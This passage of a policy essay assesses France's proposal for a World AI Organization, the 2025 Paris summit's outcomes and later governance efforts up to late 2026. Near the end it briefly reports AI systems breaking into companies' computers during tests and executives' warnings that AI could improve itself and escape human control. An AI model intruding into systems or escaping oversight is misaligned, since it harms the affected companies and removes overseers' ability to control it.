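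The commission was just as vague about the United States and China. In its summary, it wanted a "coalition of like-minded countries" to found the organisation, but elsewhere it presented France as a "point of equilibrium" between the two powers, a role that is hard to combine with membership of such a coalition. A like-minded coalition could agree sooner and on stricter rules, but American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. If both countries stayed out, the standards would mainly bind countries with few such companies to regulate.

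Neither the United States nor China was likely to join without a good reason. An American president normally needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. China had published its own plan in October 2023, which Sabatou and colleagues describe as giving every country a part in overseeing AI, whatever its wealth or political system. That is nearly the opposite of a club of like-minded countries. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) observed that international attempts to govern AI closely reflect current geopolitical tensions.

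Robert Trager and colleagues had offered one answer in August 2023, when they proposed an international AI organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the chips they need. The scheme has problems, since customs officers can't easily tell whether AI helped to make a product, and the excluded countries might retaliate. But the French proposal had no way to press countries to join, and this scheme would have given it one, especially if the whole EU had adopted it.

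The timetable was also optimistic. The commission wanted to lay the foundations at the AI summit that France was to host in late 2024 or early 2025, within about a year of the report. The Council of Europe had started work on its AI convention at the end of 2019 and needed more than four years, even though it did not have to build a new organisation or agree on seats for companies.

### The United Nations and other models

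In November 2024 the parliamentary science office published its own review of world AI governance. In it, Sabatou and colleagues described about ten uncoordinated projects and considered the OECD's technical work the most advanced. The G7's code of conduct was voluntary, and Anthropic was the only developer of frontier models that had committed to implementing it. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had formed a Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices among themselves. The AI safety summits that Britain began in 2023 had produced a declaration on government testing of new models. Companies including Mistral and Meta backed the declaration, but it had no legal force.

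Sabatou told colleagues that ten projects were too many, according to the record of the meeting, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). The science office thus largely shared the French commission's diagnosis. It called the United Nations the only fully legitimate organisation at world level. It proposed creating a specialised institution there to coordinate regulation and work to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries.

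Working through the UN would settle the question of membership, since almost every country already belongs, but it would not make those countries agree. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. A UN representative told the rapporteurs that the organisation was not yet at the stage of building an AI agency. Ifri (2024) had warned that states might keep launching competing initiatives and put off actual governance indefinitely. The French commission's coalition was a reasonable way around the delay, but only if it had a plan for bringing in the countries left out at the start.

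In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), summarised by Sabatou and colleagues, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible bodies. The first would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI. The second would set standards for the most advanced models, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third would spread access to advanced AI in poorer societies, and the fourth would gather leading researchers to work on technical safety. The French commission proposed a single organisation for the first two jobs and addressed access through "1% AI". It proposed no counterpart to the safety project, although its fund could have paid for one. It also left out compliance monitoring, which would have made its standards hard to ignore.

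### Should companies and researchers have a vote?

The best argument for mixed membership is that companies will influence the rules anyway. They know how the systems work, they own most of the computers they run on, and every government consults them. An assembly would at least make that influence public and limit it to a known share of the votes. Researchers and charities could contradict the companies as equals, and also governments, which often want to protect a national champion. The ILO has run on a similar principle for more than a century.

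The best argument against the World AI Organization is that unelected people would help make binding law. Voters can remove a government, but not the member for "private general-interest structures". The French commission did not say how the colleges would pick their members or whether those members had to come from countries that had signed the treaty, so an American executive might vote on standards that the United States had refused to accept. Companies could also have more influence than their eighth of the seats would give them, because many AI researchers and charities depend on technology money. If five members of the research college and five from the charities relied on it, companies could hope for 25 sympathetic votes out of 120, more than a fifth.

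The commission set no voting rule, which strengthens the objection. Under a simple majority, the 60 individuals and a single state could pass a standard against the wishes of the other 59 members on the state side. The individuals would rarely vote as a bloc, but governments would be reluctant to sign a treaty that allowed it. Requiring 31 votes in each half would remove the problem. Companies could then block a standard only by finding 15 allies among the other individuals.

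Few governments would accept binding laws that outsiders had voted on. The International Labour Organization avoids this problem by letting employers and workers vote on conventions while leaving each state free to decide whether to ratify them. The same rule would have made the World AI Organization much easier to join, but its standards would have bound only the countries that accepted them.

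## The Paris summit and what became of the proposals

The French commission wanted world leaders to found the World AI Organization at the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They didn't, and their closing statement doesn't mention the organization. The summit did launch a foundation very similar to the fund the commission had proposed. The other proposals were either weakened or dropped.

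Two members of the French commission worked on the summit. Bouverot ran the preparations as Macron's special envoy, with five thematic envoys under her. One of them, Martin Tisné, handled public-interest AI and later chaired the new foundation, Current AI. Aghion was not an envoy, so there is little reason to credit or blame him for the results.

Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, was responsible for global governance. He and Abhishek Singh, of India's ministry for information technology, chaired a working group on it for seven months. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. This membership resembled the mixed assembly the French commission had designed, and companies held about the same share of the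 places, a little over one eighth. But the group's job was to find points of consensus and map what needed governing, and it had no mandate to draft a treaty.

### From Bletchley to "action"

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and France, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish, before the Paris summit, their plans for handling severe risks.

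The French Artificial Intelligence Commission disliked the tone of the Bletchley summit, where it thought talk of existential risk had prevailed. It credited France with promoting a different vision there that recognised AI's risks but also emphasised its benefits, and it hoped this approach could help countries converge.

Bouverot described the new approach to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee five days before the Paris summit. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records her saying that the organisers had tried to make AI "more concrete" by showing its uses in health, industry, climate and education. They also had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and world governance.

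The summit's economic aim was obvious. Business France's brochure for the event, *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), offered investors 35 sites for data centres, low-carbon electricity and simpler procedures. Macron announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI. Governance was still officially a priority, and the engineers' association IEEE listed an "effective and inclusive framework" for it among the summit's three main objectives. But it is awkward for a host to propose a treaty binding the companies whose investment it is seeking.

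### The proposals one by one

The leaders endorsed two bodies that the United Nations had already agreed to create, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, rather than a new world organisation. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), they also promised to align existing efforts and avoid duplicating them. The French commission had complained about duplication too, but it wanted to solve this with a new organisation that could gather the others under it.

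The proposed fund survived almost unchanged. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired the parliamentary committee, put the planned foundation at €2.5 billion over five years, which matches the €500 million a year that the French commission had proposed. The foundation, Current AI, launched at the summit with $400 million in pledges, about a sixth of its five-year target of $2.5 billion. Its backers included the French government, American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, Google and Salesforce. It planned to widen access to good data, for example in health, pay for open-source tools, and develop ways to hold AI systems to account. The statement named nine founding members of the wider public-interest platform: France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, India, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco.

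Tisné's role links Current AI more closely to the report than any other outcome, though he had long worked on similar ideas in philanthropy and may have brought the plan to the French commission himself. The commission wanted the fund to be separate from the body that set standards, to prevent conflicts of interest. No such body exists, so that problem didn't arise, but Google's money raises another, because a foundation meant to support alternatives to the dominant companies depends partly on one of them. Ayah Bdeir, an engineer and entrepreneur, became Current AI's chief executive in 2025.

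The "1% AI" proposal disappeared, and nobody committed to a percentage. The leaders spoke of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build capacity, and computing power was one of many things the new platform would support.

The French commission had also hoped that the summit would establish the principle of common standards and evaluation methods, so that safety rules would not differ between countries. In their statement, the leaders agreed on no such principle and only noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Those commitments had some effect, because the summit served as a deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their risk plans in February 2025, though Mistral, which had made the same promise, did not. The technical work on common tests continued elsewhere, in a network of government AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November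 2024 and that France joined through INESIA.

The commission had proposed an international study of AI's effects on jobs, building on research at the International Labour Organization. The leaders backed a network of observatories to pool knowledge about jobs, training and working conditions, which is close to what the commission asked for. The commission had also wanted to look at the people whose feedback trains AI models. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking for himself, raised the same subject at the parliamentary hearing, describing "click workers" in poor countries who prepare data for companies in rich ones. The leaders' statement doesn't mention these workers.

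### Who signed, and who refused

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU governments' delegations had voted for the text, as a non-binding instrument, by the evening of 6 February, before the summit began. The official list of signatories numbers 58 states, although it counts Estonia twice. China, India, Japan and Brazil signed, as did the European Commission, the African Union's commission and a few private organisations. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, was the only AI company among them.

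The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement (Business Standard, 2025). A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The first complaint is close to the French commission's own criticism of earlier declarations. The second looks sincere, since three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. Many people still suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, but the government denied this.

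The American government gave no detailed reasons, but Vice-President JD Vance set out its position in his speech to the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He also criticised Europe's digital rules and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

The French approach did not produce the convergence the commission had hoped for. The United States, Britain and China had all signed the Bletchley declaration, but of the three only China signed in Paris. It would be unfair to blame this mainly on the French approach. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and his administration, which disliked a statement about inclusion, would hardly have preferred one about catastrophe. Emphasising the benefits of AI reduced the summit's safety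 content without winning over the US government, which it was most likely to please.

### The complaint about safety

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He argued that AI systems might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly to address misuse, loss of control and economic disruption. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, also called the summit a missed opportunity and said that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously.

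The text supports them. The leaders praised the earlier safety summits, but the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing under the heading of trust and safety was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* described the text as building on the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. The text does refer to those declarations, but its treatment of risk does not build on them.

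Bouverot had already answered for the organisers at the National Assembly, where she argued that experimenting with AI would reduce people's fears. The more they understood it, she argued, the more they would see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks instead of science fiction. The organisers could also point out that trust was one of their five themes. Bouverot's argument has some merit, since a public that has never used AI can't judge it well. But people can't learn from drafting letters with a chatbot whether the next model will help an attacker break into a hospital.

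The leaders had better evidence available in the first *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio had chaired this review of research by about 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and it came out on 29 January 2025 so that the summit could discuss it. It set out what researchers knew and disputed about misuse, malfunctions and wider social risks, without recommending policies. Although it was the closest yet to the IPCC-style assessment that the French commission wanted, the leaders did not mention it in their statement.

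### After Paris

Later initiatives took up parts of the work that the French commission had planned for one organisation, though its report didn't necessarily inspire them. The UN's two bodies, for instance, came from proposals by the UN's own advisory group. The table compares each initiative with the three missions in the French proposal: setting binding standards, assessing what is known, and choosing projects of worldwide interest.

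| Initiative | Nearest mission | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | Assessing knowledge | No |
| Current AI, February 2025 | Projects | No |
| China's World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | Standards and projects | No binding rules in the proposal |
| UN scientific panel, August 2025 | Assessing knowledge | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, August 2025 | None: a forum for discussion | No |
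| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Projects | No |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Standards, through a possible new institution | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Standards for evaluation | No |
| UN Secretary-General's framework, requested November 2026 | Standards | Not yet written |

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the exception to all these noes, but it binds only the countries that ratify it.

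India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was easy to sign because its promises on sharing AI more widely were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Leading developers also promised to improve testing in more languages and to share anonymised usage data that would help governments study jobs and skills. These promises gave some support to two of the French commission's ideas, studying work and improving evaluation, but the companies set the terms.

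At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. He noted that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. The "1% AI" proposal used a similar figure, but Guterres asked for a fixed sum, while funding under the French scheme would have grown with the industry's investment.

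### The United Nations and China

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Governments and others meet once a year in the Dialogue. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

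The UN's design is better than the French commission's in one respect, because it keeps scientists separate from rule-making. Its weakness is that the UN has nobody to write the rules.

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, where it would probably be based. China presented it as open to all and stressed access for developing countries and coordination on rules and standards. The United States had refused to sign France's statement and China was promoting its own organisation, so France had little chance of playing the balancing role the commission had imagined for it.

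### The return of safety in late 2026

The tone changed after several AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission cited such incidents. They called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to do their work. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

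This was closer to the World AI Organization's first mission than anything agreed in Paris, and it mentioned verification, which the French plan lacked. But France was not among the signatories at the launch, as Le Monde Informatique noted in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The magazine cautioned that not signing did not necessarily mean opposing the principle, and the French minister for AI had not explained the decision. Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China had not signed either.

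Two days later the Security Council met to discuss AI. Executives from three of the largest AI companies told the council that AI systems might soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to the Developpez.com article *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Trump took a different approach that month and had a group of technology executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

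Macron then convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and on 9 November they produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. A later list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, and drops Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

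The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to maintain the ability to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also accepted independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The developers acknowledged the danger of users removing safeguards from open models. The French commission's published case for openness had offered no remedy for that danger, and neither the commission nor the developers set a limit on open models.

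The Paris Call is the closest France has come to the common evaluation standards that the commission wanted from the 2025 summit. Companies and states both signed it, but it has no assembly, votes or budget. The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and compliance depends on standards that national authorities set or recognise. The French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, so the call leaves out all of Chinese AI and two of the largest American developers.

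Even so, the change since February 2025 was large. Macron now spoke of AI's real risks to collective security, and the new statement focused on dangers missing from the summit's. Britain, which had found the earlier text too weak on security, was willing to sign.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, funded jointly by governments, businesses and philanthropies,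 to give every country a basic level of computing power. The proposal has the same aim as "1% AI" and is more specific about what countries would receive, but it doesn't fix anyone's contribution.

Guterres's deadline is about as tight as the French commission's for laying the foundations of a world body. He is asking for a framework rather than a new organisation, and he can use the existing panel and Dialogue. But the UN can't force the United States to accept the result, and the American government opposed even the appointment of the panel's scientists.
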